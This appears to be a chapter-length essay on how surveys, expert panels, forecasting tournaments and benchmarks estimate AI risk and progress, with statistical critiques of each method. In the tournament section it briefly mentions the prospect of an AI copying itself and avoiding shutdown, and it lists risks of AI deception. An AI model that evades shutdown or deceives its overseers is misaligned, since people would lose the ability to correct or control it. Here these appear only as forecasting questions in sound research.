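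AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. According to its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), the first two surveys had almost identical questions and went to researchers who had recently published at NeurIPS or ICML, two major machine-learning conferences. The 2022 survey had 738 respondents. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes the 2023 survey, which added three more conferences and a journal. The team wrote to about 20,000 researchers, offered them $50 each and received 2,778 responses, or 15% of those it reached.

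AI Impacts ran the fourth survey in December 2024 but did not publish the results until September 2026. About a tenth of the people it contacted responded, according to a Czech news report, SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. The median estimate of the chance of human extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment was 10% and the mean was 18%, based on answers from 1,489 people. According to other press reports, a quarter of respondents said 1% or less and a quarter said 25% or more.

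In 2023 the median answer to the most general question of this kind was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. The median has apparently since doubled to 10%, but opinion may have changed much less. Respondents favour round numbers, so the median jumps from 5% to 10% once half of them answer 10% or more. Between 41% and 51% already gave such answers in 2023, depending on the question's wording.

AI Impacts also asks when "high-level machine intelligence" will be feasible, meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents assume that science continues without major disruption, and each gives three pairs of a year and a probability. The team fits a smooth curve to each person's answers and averages the curves. The averaged curve reached a 50% probability in 2061 in the first survey, 2060 in the second and 2047 in the third.

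An averaged date can hide wide disagreement. Suppose one researcher is certain that such machines will exist by 2035 and another is certain that they won't exist before 2100. The average of their probabilities is 50% from 2035 to 2100, although neither expects the machines to arrive in that period.

Surveying thousands of researchers doesn't remove this disagreement either. It only makes the estimate of their average opinion more precise. The 1,321 answers to the general extinction question in 2023 averaged 16.2%, but they ranged from 0% to 100%, with a standard deviation of 23 percentage points. Dividing that standard deviation by the square root of 1,321 gives a standard error of about 0.6 points, so the average opinion of researchers like those who responded lies within about 1.2 points of 16.2%.

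Most respondents in 2023 were unsure whether high-level machine intelligence would turn out well or badly. About 68% thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of these optimists gave at least a 5% chance to something as bad as human extinction. Among the pessimists, 59% gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely good outcome.

### Answers that depend on the question

Some respondents answered a differently worded question about when machines would be able to do every occupation, rather than every task, better and more cheaply than people. The average forecast in 2023 reached 50% in 2116, 69 years later than for tasks. The gap was more than sixty years in each of the first three surveys. But an occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that could do every task could presumably do every occupation too.

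Grace and colleagues don't know why respondents answered the question about tasks differently from the one about all occupations. Respondents were told to assume that science would continue without disruption only in the question about tasks. Before the question about all occupations, they considered truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, then named a job that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about particular jobs may have made them think of obstacles. Some may also have estimated when companies would replace their workers, although the question was about when this would be feasible.

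A simpler change of wording also had a large effect. Half of the respondents gave the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of high-level machine intelligence. The other half gave the probability that it would arrive within 10, 20 and 40 years. The first group's forecast reached 50% after 17 years and the second group's after 34. AI Impacts doesn't know which version is more accurate, so it gives them equal weight to produce the published date of 2047.

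Many AI researchers probably have no fixed opinion about when machines will be able to do everything and form one only when surveyed, which would explain their inconsistent answers. An astronomer's figures for the yearly chance of an asteroid impact and the average time between impacts agree because both come from the same calculation. AI researchers even disagree about whether artificial general intelligence already exists. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports a small poll from October 2026 in which 22% of 103 AI researchers said that it did, while 52% said that reaching it would take a fundamental breakthrough. The poll defined it as a system that matches a well-trained person across a wide range of intellectual tasks.

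Changes between surveys are more informative than the dates themselves, because AI Impacts repeats the wording of its questions. Even the later of the two forecasts in 2023, 34 years, was sooner than the combined forecast of 37 years from 2022, so opinion did shift. ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out between the two surveys and may have justified a revision. But researchers can't have held the forecast very firmly if one eventful year could move it by 13 years, after it had moved by only one year between 2016 and 2022.

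The wording also affects the answers about extinction. In 2023 AI Impacts randomly gave each respondent one of three questions:

| Chance that AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| At any time, from any advance in AI | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| At any time, because people cannot control AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Within 100 years, from any advance in AI | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

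Losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause extinction, so extinction from loss of control can't be more likely than extinction from AI overall. Yet the median and mean estimates were both higher for loss of control. A difference between the means this large would occur by chance less than 1% of the time, and the same pattern appeared in 2022. Mentioning a cause in the question may make the disaster easier to imagine.

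Respondents also divided 100% among possible long-run outcomes, assuming that high-level machine intelligence would exist. On average, they gave 9% to "extremely bad" outcomes, with human extinction as the question's example. If people's views were consistent, this figure should be at least about as high as the 16.2% for extinction or disempowerment. It may have been lower because any percentage given to disaster had to be taken from another outcome.

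It is also unclear which disasters the respondents had in mind. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Katja Grace, who led the surveys, concedes that many may have been thinking of something other than literal extinction. One respondent could answer 20% thinking that AI might leave people permanently powerless but alive, while another could give the same answer thinking that it might kill everyone. Headlines about a "risk of extinction" can therefore mislead readers.

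Grace is less worried that people who say 5% mean a much smaller probability, which the Forecasting Research Institute's experiment with college graduates might suggest. She argues that someone who means one in a million but feels obliged to give a whole number would write 0% or 1%. Researchers who have thought a lot about the subject also give numbers similar to or somewhat higher than those from researchers who haven't. This is a good reason to think the respondents meant what they wrote, but it doesn't show that they had evidence for it.

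### Who answers

Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that estimates run too high because the field attracts people who already worry about AI. A survey can add a second bias if worried researchers are also more likely to respond. Suppose 41% of respondents put the risk at 10% or more, but researchers with this view were twice as likely to respond as the rest. The share among everyone invited would then be 26%. In 2023, 85% of the people contacted did not respond, so an imbalance like this could easily go unnoticed.

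AI Impacts has several replies. Its invitation described the subject only as the future of AI progress, so most people didn't know the survey would ask about extinction. About 15% of those who looked at the questions left without answering any, but extinction didn't come up until the third page. Of those who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end. The median would still have been 5% even if everyone who dropped out or skipped an extinction question had been the least worried.

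The best reply to the concern that alarmed researchers were more likely to respond is that people who had hardly thought about the issue also gave a median of 5%. AI Impacts asked respondents how much they had thought about the social effects of machines smarter than humans. Those who answered "a little" or "very little" had at most discussed it a few times, so they are unlikely to have joined the survey to raise an alarm. Only about 10% of all respondents said the subject was a particular interest of theirs, which limits how many could have come from the AI safety community.

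Other differences between respondents and non-respondents seem to skew the results in opposite directions. Women responded at about two-thirds of the usual rate and expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad. People whose first degree was from Asia also responded less often than average, but they gave higher probabilities of extinction or disempowerment. AI Impacts accepts that some bias may remain and suggests paying some people much more than $50 to see whether reluctant researchers answer differently. The fourth survey had more room for bias because its response rate was lower.

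These checks make it unlikely that the 5% median came from alarmists who were eager to respond. They do less to address Narayanan and Kapoor's concern about who enters the field. Everyone AI Impacts invited had chosen to work on AI, and people who expect little from a technology seldom devote their careers to it. Only a small share of respondents had a particular interest in smarter-than-human machines, which suggests that fear of such machines did not draw most of them to the field, but many could still have started with high expectations of AI's power.

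Critics have also objected to the survey's wording and connections. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* links it to effective altruism, a movement that aims to do the most good with its resources and increasingly treats AI as an existential threat. Some critics think this preoccupation distracts from present harms such as discrimination. AI Impacts points out that half of the respondents got questions about everyday dangers, including misinformation and inequality, before any mention of extinction. It adds that it has little reason to please its funders because money for such surveys has been easy to find.

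### From opinion to evidence

The answers from researchers who had hardly thought about the social effects of advanced AI are reassuring about bias, but if their median is the same as everyone else's, the figure may not come from their expertise. They may have picked it up from colleagues or the news, or chosen 5% because it seems a suitable number for something unlikely but serious.

Averaging many rough guesses can still give an accurate result if their errors are independent, because people who guess too high cancel out people who guess too low. Errors that people share don't cancel. If the errors of any two respondents have a correlation of ρ, the average of n answers is only as accurate as the average of

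n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With 1,321 answers and a correlation of 0.2, this comes to about five. The value of 0.2 is only an illustration, since nobody can measure errors about an event that hasn't happened. But researchers who read the same papers and use the same systems probably share some errors, and inviting another ten thousand of them would hardly help.

AI researchers' knowledge of progress in their field is more relevant to when machines will be able to do a given task than to whether people would survive the result. AI Impacts itself treats the numbers as rough estimates and mainly concludes that some people who work in AI do worry about extinction, contrary to what had often been claimed. The surveys therefore remove one reason for confidence that AI is safe, but they do not establish how dangerous it is.

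### A panel of 272 experts

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) used the Delphi method to get more considered answers than the first reactions a survey records. Over three rounds in late 2025, 272 experts estimated how much harm each of 24 risks would do in the next five years, on a scale from negligible to catastrophic. A catastrophe meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or civilisation-scale damage to something like democracy or privacy.

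The panel estimated that 18 of the 24 risks each had at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by late 2030 if organisations and governments took no new AI-specific precautions. The highest estimate was 21.5%, for AI with dangerous capabilities such as deception or weapons design. With practical precautions, the panel still put five risks above 10% and all 24 above 5%.

The 18 risks are not independent, so the experts' answers don't imply an 85% chance of at least one catastrophe within five years. If the risks were independent and each had exactly a 10% chance, the chance of no catastrophe would be 0.9^18, or about 15%, and the chance of at least one would be about 85%, which few of the experts can have meant.

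The categories overlap. An AI that helped someone make a biological weapon could count both as a dangerous capability and under weapons and cyberattacks. Another of the 24, a race between developers, is more a cause of other disasters than a separate one. The risks also depend on shared factors such as the speed of AI progress. Suppose progress has a 25% chance of being fast, and each of the 18 catastrophes has a 40% chance if it is fast and no chance if it is slow. Each catastrophe then has a 10% chance overall, but the chance of at least one is only about 25%, because they tend to happen together or not at all.

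The panel's average estimates imply at least a 21.5% chance of an AI catastrophe by late 2030 without further precautions. That is the chance of the most likely catastrophe, and the chance of at least one catastrophe can't be lower, however much the risks overlap.

That is less extreme than it sounds, because the financial threshold is fairly low. The scale treats $100 billion of damage as equivalent to a million deaths, or $100,000 per life. Hurricane Katrina alone did more damage than that in 2005. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the thresholds may not match, and that experts may have concentrated on one kind of harm, such as financial loss, because it was easier to quantify. An expert who put the chance of catastrophe from false information at 10% might have been imagining a stock market crash rather than mass death. The panel's answers therefore can't confirm or contradict what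 AI Impacts' respondents said about extinction.

The format may also have raised the numbers. The experts divided their probability among five levels of severity, and someone with no idea what to expect might put 20% on each, including catastrophe. The published figures are averages, which a few very high answers can pull up, as the gap between the mean and the median in AI Impacts' surveys shows. Saeri and colleagues present their figures as a summary of belief, not as calibrated frequencies, and use them mainly to compare the risks. Most of these distortions affect all 24 risks, so the ranking is probably more reliable than the percentages.

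### Putting the question to language models

Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, put AI Impacts' general question about extinction or disempowerment to 241 language models from 33 developers. He asked each model five times at every available setting for how long it reasons before answering. At default settings, the models' median answer was 10%. The middle 90% of models ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%, compared with 0% to 70% for the middle 90% of AI researchers' answers in 2023.

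The models' similar answers are weaker evidence than the same agreement among 241 people who had answered separately. Developers train language models on vast collections of text, much of it shared, which may well include AI Impacts' question and the published answers to it. In 18% of their explanations, the models referred to surveys, experts or forecasters. Kauk concludes that the answers are unlikely to be independent judgements and probably reflect what people have written, as modified by the developers' later training. In Goldman's terms, the models resemble a guru's followers, so counting them adds little to the evidence in the original texts.

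Two of Kauk's findings are harder to explain as simple copying. More expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher estimates, rising from about 7% for the cheapest to 13% for the most expensive. Models that reasoned for longer gave roughly the same best estimate but raised the upper end of their range. The higher estimates from capable models might reflect better information about their own abilities. They might equally reflect more exposure to the literature on AI risk, in which worried authors are probably over-represented. Newer models' estimates were also closer together but no higher, which could be due to better knowledge or to more similar training.

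Developers could help separate these explanations by training a model without any published estimates of AI risk and seeing whether it still gives an estimate of about 10%. They could also check whether models' estimates vary with their measured abilities. But even exact information about its own abilities would give a model no special insight into how its successors will behave or how governments will respond, and the risk depends largely on both.

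The models' agreement could also distort later surveys. A researcher who asks a chatbot before answering will probably see a figure near 10% and little sign that researchers' estimates range from 0% to 100%. If many respondents did this, their answers would converge even though nobody had learned anything new about the risk.

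## Forecasting tournaments and panels on AI

People in a forecasting tournament work for months on questions such as the chance of human extinction, which a survey respondent may spend a minute on. They read one another's arguments and can win money for doing well. The Forecasting Research Institute, which Philip Tetlock co-founded, held a tournament about threats to humanity in 2022. The institute wanted to know whether argument would bring people with opposing views closer together, and whether accuracy on short-term questions could show whose long-term forecasts to trust. Ezra Karger, its research director, says in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* that officials who debate these risks already rely on unstated forecasts. He therefore also wanted to put some forecasts on record, although both the superforecasters and the experts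 might be wrong.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes a tournament held from June to October 2022 with 169 participants, about half of them superforecasters and the rest experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and related subjects. There were 172 questions, some about the next two years and others about 2030, 2050 or 2100. Participants first forecast alone, then in teams of only experts or only superforecasters, then in mixed teams, and finally after seeing another team's work.

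Forecasts for 2100 can't be checked in time to reward accuracy, so for the long-term questions the organisers asked participants to predict one another's forecasts and rewarded those who did so well, a method called reciprocal scoring. If each forecaster expects the others to work towards the truth, the best guess at their answers is the forecaster's own best estimate of the truth. Researchers had tried the method on questions such as the effects of Covid-19 policies, where it worked as well as ordinary scoring. The organisers also offered bonuses to people who both predicted others well and wrote persuasive explanations.

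*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* points out that reciprocal scoring works only if extra effort brings forecasters closer to the truth and they have no easier way to guess what others will say. Extra effort may not help much in forecasting extinction from AI, since there is little evidence to find. The second condition would fail if anyone repeated the tournament, because participants could start from the published medians and adjust them slightly.

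The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* gives the medians for all causes in the table below. A catastrophe here means the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years.

| Median forecast for 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Human extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% (AI experts only) |

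Estimates varied widely around the median in each group. A quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI at 12% or more, and another quarter put it at 0.25% or less. A quarter of the superforecasters put it at 1% or more, and another quarter put it close to zero. People who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give them for nuclear weapons and pandemics, so part of the disagreement was probably about how fragile humanity is, not about AI.

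The experts were not a random sample of their fields. About 42% of them had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. About half of the experts dropped out before the end, while only about a fifth of the superforecasters did. People who already took extinction seriously probably had more reason to join and stay. The 3% may therefore be a poor estimate of what AI experts in general believe, although AI Impacts' much larger surveys have produced similar medians.

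Four months of argument changed few minds, even among the most active participants. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, find this puzzling if the participants were weighing evidence as Bayes' rule prescribes, because each side should then have treated the other's opinion as evidence and moved some way towards it. It is less puzzling if people look for evidence that supports what they already believe, and do so more freely when they will never face the embarrassment of being proved wrong. The forecasts fit this explanation, since the participants most worried about AI gave especially extreme answers about the distant future but not about the next few years.

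Some of the reasons may also have been practical. One participant recalled waiting more than a week for replies to written comments and having forgotten the details by then. Another wanted to settle disagreements in calls, which the tournament didn't offer.

The participants who best predicted others' forecasts gave lower estimates of every risk. This could be a sign of good judgement, but people often assume that others think as they do. If the participants assumed this, those with views near the middle of the group would predict the group well whether or not it was right. The most worried participants did overestimate how worried the others were.

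### What divides sceptical and worried forecasters

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tried again with fewer people. For the study reported in *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, it recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 experts who were worried about AI. It found the worried experts through effective altruists and staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the study. Over eight weeks the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried expert spent 31.

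At the start, the median sceptic put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 0.1% and the median worried expert put it at 25%, the figures Lohn quotes. By the end, the medians were 0.12% and 20%, and many participants who had changed their estimates did not attribute the change to the discussion. Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap.

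The participants then looked for cruxes, questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would do most to change their minds. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models, or a similar group would find that an AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. Theoretical arguments had not swayed most sceptics, but they said a real demonstration would. The worried group would be somewhat reassured if years of AI progress produced no such finding.

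Yet one of the strongest cruxes would be expected to close only about 5% of the gap, or 1.2 of 22.7 percentage points for the median pair. Logic limits what anyone can expect from a single question, because a forecaster's present estimate must equal the average of the estimates they would hold after each possible answer, weighted by how likely each answer is. Suppose a worried expert at 20% thinks there is a 50% chance of a finding of dangerous abilities. If the finding would raise her estimate to 25%, its absence must lower it to 15%, which is still far above the sceptics' estimates.

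Some of the two groups' other forecasts were closer than their headline figures. Both gave about a 90% chance that AI would outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the worried group 40%, that AI would cause human extinction, a large fall in population or very low well-being within a thousand years. But the worried group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future around 2045, while the sceptics' median date was 2450.

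The sceptics and the worried experts disagreed about how soon AI would far surpass people at everything, how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. More fundamentally, they disagreed about which past cases to reason from. The sceptics reasoned from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. The worried experts pointed out that the arrival of humans wiped out large mammals on most continents, and expected something similar once people were no longer the most intelligent beings. This is again the problem of choosing a reference class, and eight weeks of discussion did not resolve it.

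One of the odder findings in *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2025) was that both groups considered a change of mind among their own peers highly informative. That is reasonable if the peers have learned something, but it also means that a group's opinion can stay the same because each member is waiting for the others to change their minds.

### Scoring the first 38 questions

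By mid-2025, the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports how the participants did. The table gives the average probability each group had assigned to the actual outcomes of four questions about AI.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
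|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups had expected slower progress, superforecasters especially. When each group's four probabilities are multiplied together, the actual results are about 65 times more likely under the experts' forecasts than under the superforecasters'. That would be strong evidence for the experts' view of AI if the four questions were independent. But all four results reflect the same surprise, that language models improved faster than expected, so they are closer to one observation than to four.

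Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, whereas superforecasters had predicted $4.50 and experts $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year, compared with forecasts of 320,000 from superforecasters and 600,000 from experts. The experts expected faster change than the superforecasters in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate for AI but less accurate for climate technology. A general tendency to expect rapid technological change would explain both results, so the experts' better AI forecasts may not reflect special knowledge of AI.

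Across all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate. Both did far better than a sample of the educated public, who scored about as well as the bottom 3% of participants. But the individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that continued the current trend. Tetlock had found the same with political experts twenty years earlier. The rules had an advantage because many of the questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a good deal, but still didn't beat the rule that continued the trend.

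Short-term accuracy had almost no correlation with estimates of the various long-term risks, although the organisers had hoped that the most accurate forecasters would share a view about them. This doesn't prove that accuracy is irrelevant to long-term judgement. With only 38 questions, few of them about AI, luck accounts for much of the difference between participants' scores and would obscure any real connection. The next batch of answers will come in 2030. One question is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% probability and experts 9%.

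Even those answers will test forecasts only eight years ahead. A few longer records suggest that the value of expertise depends on the subject. *Long range subjective probability* scores forecasts that specialists and generalists made in 1988 and 1997 about the following 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists were better at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but no better at predicting changes to national borders. AI specialists have no past transition to transformative AI to study, unlike nuclear specialists, who can study a number of past nuclear programmes.

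### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The institute's next project was a panel that answers new questions about AI every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) presents the first results from more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. Arvind Narayanan's co-authorship is consistent with his criticism of extinction estimates, since he and Kapoor favour forecasts of milestones that people can check within a few years, and most of the panel's questions are about such milestones.

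A panel's forecasts can be uncertain because individual experts give wide ranges and because the experts disagree with one another. Murphy and colleagues found that these two sources accounted for roughly equal shares of the variation in the forecasts. A reader who asked only one confident expert, or looked only at the panel's median, would miss about half of the uncertainty.

An early result also shows that the wording of a question can mislead the people who report the answers. The institute described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030 and asked what percentage of panellists would then say that each description fitted best. The average expert answered 23% for rapid progress. The institute at first reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress. Readers, including titotal, objected that a predicted share of votes is not a probability. Someone who is certain that the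 panel will split 25% for slow, 50% for moderate and 25% for rapid will answer 25% for rapid progress while seeing no chance that most of the panel will choose it. By early December 2025 the institute had corrected its report.

Another complaint was that the slow scenario is fairly ambitious. In it, AI can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and robots can make coffee in some homes. Panellists who expected less had no lower option. The institute replied that it had asked only which scenario fitted best. The complaint still matters for reading later results, because the panel's "slow progress" scenario includes these advances in AI.

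Respondents to Wave 8, in April and May 2026, were asked when most panellists would agree that artificial general intelligence exists. To qualify, a system on the market had to outperform 90% of the professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert gave an 80% chance of agreement before 2100 and a 50% chance that, if agreement came, it would come by 2050. Because the second figure is conditional, the two together imply only about a 40% chance of agreement by 2050 (half of 80%).

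The panel also forecast METR's time horizons, which measure how long human experts would take to do the software tasks that an AI can complete at a given success rate. When the survey opened on 20 April, the record at 80% success was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, with the survey still open, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3.1 hours. In under three weeks, the record had risen by more than four-fifths of the increase that the median expert had predicted over eight months.

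Among panellists who answered in mid-2025 and again nine months later, experts and superforecasters both raised their estimates of how much AI will have changed society by 2040. Superforecasters raised theirs about twice as much, which narrowed the gap between the two groups. This suggests that they respond to evidence about AI's abilities, but such evidence is much less directly relevant to whether people could control a far more capable system.

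Wave 9, in May and June 2026, covered harm from AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that the median expert gave a 62% chance, and the median superforecaster 70%, that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050. The median forecast in both groups was a 25% chance that such an event, if it happened, would come by 2031. Multiplying the medians gives a rough overall chance by 2031 of 16% for experts and 18% for superforecasters.

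The 272 experts in Saeri and colleagues' Delphi study gave figures that imply at least a 21.5% chance of an AI catastrophe by late 2030. This is higher than the panel's forecast, even though the Delphi study's threshold was a million deaths and the panel's was 50. The gap is partly because the Delphi figure assumed no new precautions, while the panel forecast what would actually happen. The Delphi study also counted civilisation-scale damage to things like democracy, which could build up over several years without any single catastrophic event. Both used a financial threshold of $100 billion, so forecasters thinking mainly about money were answering more similar questions. The Delphi figure is also an average, while the panel's is a median. Given these differences, the two results neither confirm nor contradict each other.

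Experts in Wave 9 also answered a question about a far worse event, in which AI causes the deaths of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. Their median forecasts depended on how fast AI advances up to 2030.

| AI progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The forecasts compare a world in which AI progress turns out to be rapid with one in which it turns out to be slow. These worlds could also differ in other ways, such as how hard AI companies compete, and slowing progress by law might not change those things. The last column therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a government could cut the risk by four-fifths by slowing AI down. Forecasters would need a separate question about the effect of such a law.

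In Wave 10, the panel considered benefits under the same scenarios. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports that the median expert expected American life expectancy to reach 95 by 2100 if progress is rapid, compared with 85 if it is slow. The panel therefore associated rapid progress with both longer lives and a larger risk of mass death, and a policy that responds to only one of these forecasts would ignore relevant evidence.

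### Can a track record expose exaggerated tail risks?

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that past performance on rare events can't be used to choose between forecasters, because systematic overestimation of tail risks is "simply empirically undetectable". They imagine two forecasters, F and G, and events whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F always gives the true probability. G does too, except that G never goes below 1%. They calculate that showing with 95% confidence that F is the better forecaster would take on the order of a hundred million questions with the logarithmic score, and a trillion with the Brier score.

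These numbers depend on F and G answering different questions. Most of the variation in their scores then comes from luck, because one forecaster may get more questions with surprising outcomes. In a tournament, everyone can answer the same questions, and luck then affects both forecasters equally. Whenever the true probability is above 1%, F and G give the same answer and get the same score, so their scores can differ only on the remaining questions.

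The calculation can be redone for this case. What follows is rough arithmetic that does not come from the essay. If the true probability is p, and p is below 1%, F's expected lead in logarithmic score is

p ln(p / 0.01) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p) / 0.99).

Averaged over all values of p from 0 to 1%, this is about 0.0025. Only one question in a hundred has so low a probability, so the average lead over all questions is about 0.000025. The variance of the difference between the two scores happens to be about 0.000025 as well. For F to come out ahead with 95% confidence after N questions, the expected total lead must be at least 1.645 standard deviations:

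0.000025 N ≥ 1.645 √(0.000025 N).

This gives an N of about 108,000, roughly a thousandth of the essay's figure. If the organisers choose only events with true probabilities below 1%, about 1,100 questions are enough. For the Brier score, the same method gives around 80,000 and 800 respectively, far below the trillion.

About a thousand events are enough to show that G's probabilities are too high. If G gives 1% to each of 1,000 unrelated events whose true probabilities average 0.5%, G expects about ten to happen, but only about five will. A larger exaggeration would show up with fewer events.

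A track record can therefore show that a forecaster overrates rare events in general, provided that it covers enough questions about rare, unrelated events. A thousand questions about one war would amount to far fewer independent tests. So far nobody in this field has asked nearly enough questions. The institute has scored 38 from its tournament, and the Good Judgment Project asked about 500 in four years, most of them not about rare events.

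Testing forecasters on more questions would still not show that skill at judging coups or earthquakes carries over to AI. A good record on a thousand rare events would remove the suspicion that a forecaster inflates every small probability, but it would not establish whether 1% is right for human extinction. No feasible number of questions could distinguish a forecaster who is right to say one in a million from one who should have said one in ten million.

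Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the logarithmic score's infinite penalty pushes estimates up. A forecaster who thinks a risk is equally likely to be 2% or one in a million gets her best expected score by reporting the average, about 1%. That is the correct probability given her beliefs, but readers may take it for a confident estimate and not realize she thinks there is an even chance that the risk is only one in a million.

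### AI systems as forecasters

AI systems can answer thousands of questions at little cost, so they might provide the long track records that human forecasters lack. The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which tests AI systems on events that haven't happened yet, so the answers can't be in their training data. Some questions come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and others are about published data, such as share prices or economic statistics. In October 2025, the institute reported that GPT-4, released in 2023, had a difficulty-adjusted Brier score of 0.131 (lower is better), while GPT-4.5, released in early 2025, scored 0.101.

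In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute announced in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several systems had probably caught up with superforecasters. The leading AI entry, from the company Cassi AI, uses several language models that break a question into smaller ones, search for recent news and combine their estimates. The superforecasters were still slightly ahead of it overall, but a lead that large would arise by chance 41% of the time if the two were equally accurate. For entries from xAI and Google DeepMind, the figure was around 15%. These results fail to show a difference, which is weaker than showing that there is none. On questions from markets and forecasting sites, which often call for judgement about one-off events, Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters' median.

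Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, had criticised such comparisons before that announcement. It has a commercial interest in the outcome, but several of its objections in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) concern the design of the test and still apply:

- The superforecasters answered only one set of questions, in 2024. AI systems now answer different ones, and a statistical adjustment has to make up for the difference.
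- Many questions are about weather, sport or finance, where quick access to data helps more than judgement does.
- New systems enter every two weeks, so one may eventually beat the superforecasters by luck. If each of 20 slightly inferior systems had an independent 5% chance of doing so, the chance that at least one would succeed is 64%.

Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* reports that some models copy market prices. When GPT-4.5 was given these prices along with the questions, its forecasts had a 0.994 correlation with them, and 26 of its 122 answers matched them exactly. A system that copies a good market will score well, but it will be no help on a question that no market covers.

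Professional forecasters still led individual AI systems on another leaderboard, FutureEval, according to *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review on the Effective Altruism Forum. The review also questions studies that test models on past events, because information about the outcome can leak into the test.

The institute accepts that its comparison with the 2024 forecasts becomes less reliable over time, and it plans to collect new forecasts from superforecasters in autumn 2026. People and machines could then answer the same questions, which would make a real difference between them much easier to detect, as with F and G.

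## What measurements and experiments on present AI systems can settle

Researchers can test today's AI systems to establish what a particular model did under particular conditions. Forecasting the effects of transformative AI from those results requires further assumptions, such as that a trend will continue or that stronger models will behave like weaker ones.

### How METR measures a time horizon

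Many forecasts of AI progress start from METR's time horizons. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, defined the 50% time horizon as the time people typically take over tasks that a model completes half the time. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, from a research group that collects data on AI, describes how METR estimates it:

1. People with relevant expertise do the tasks, and METR records how long they take.
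2. Each model attempts each task about eight times.
3. METR fits a logistic curve, which gives the model's chance of success on a task of any length.

Let t be the time a person needs, h the 50% horizon, and b a number for how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The model's chance of success is then

1 / (1 + (t/h)^b),

which is one half when t equals h. METR looks for the values of h and b that fit the results best.

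In August 2025 METR estimated that GPT-5 had a 50% time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, as tdo (2025) noted in *tdko's Shortform*, a forum thread. If the success rate is a logistic function of the natural log of task length, those two values imply a slope b of about 0.8 and determine the rest of the curve.

| Time a person needs | GPT-5's chance of success on the fitted curve |
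|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 99% |
| 25 minutes | 80% |
| 2 hours 17 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 26% |

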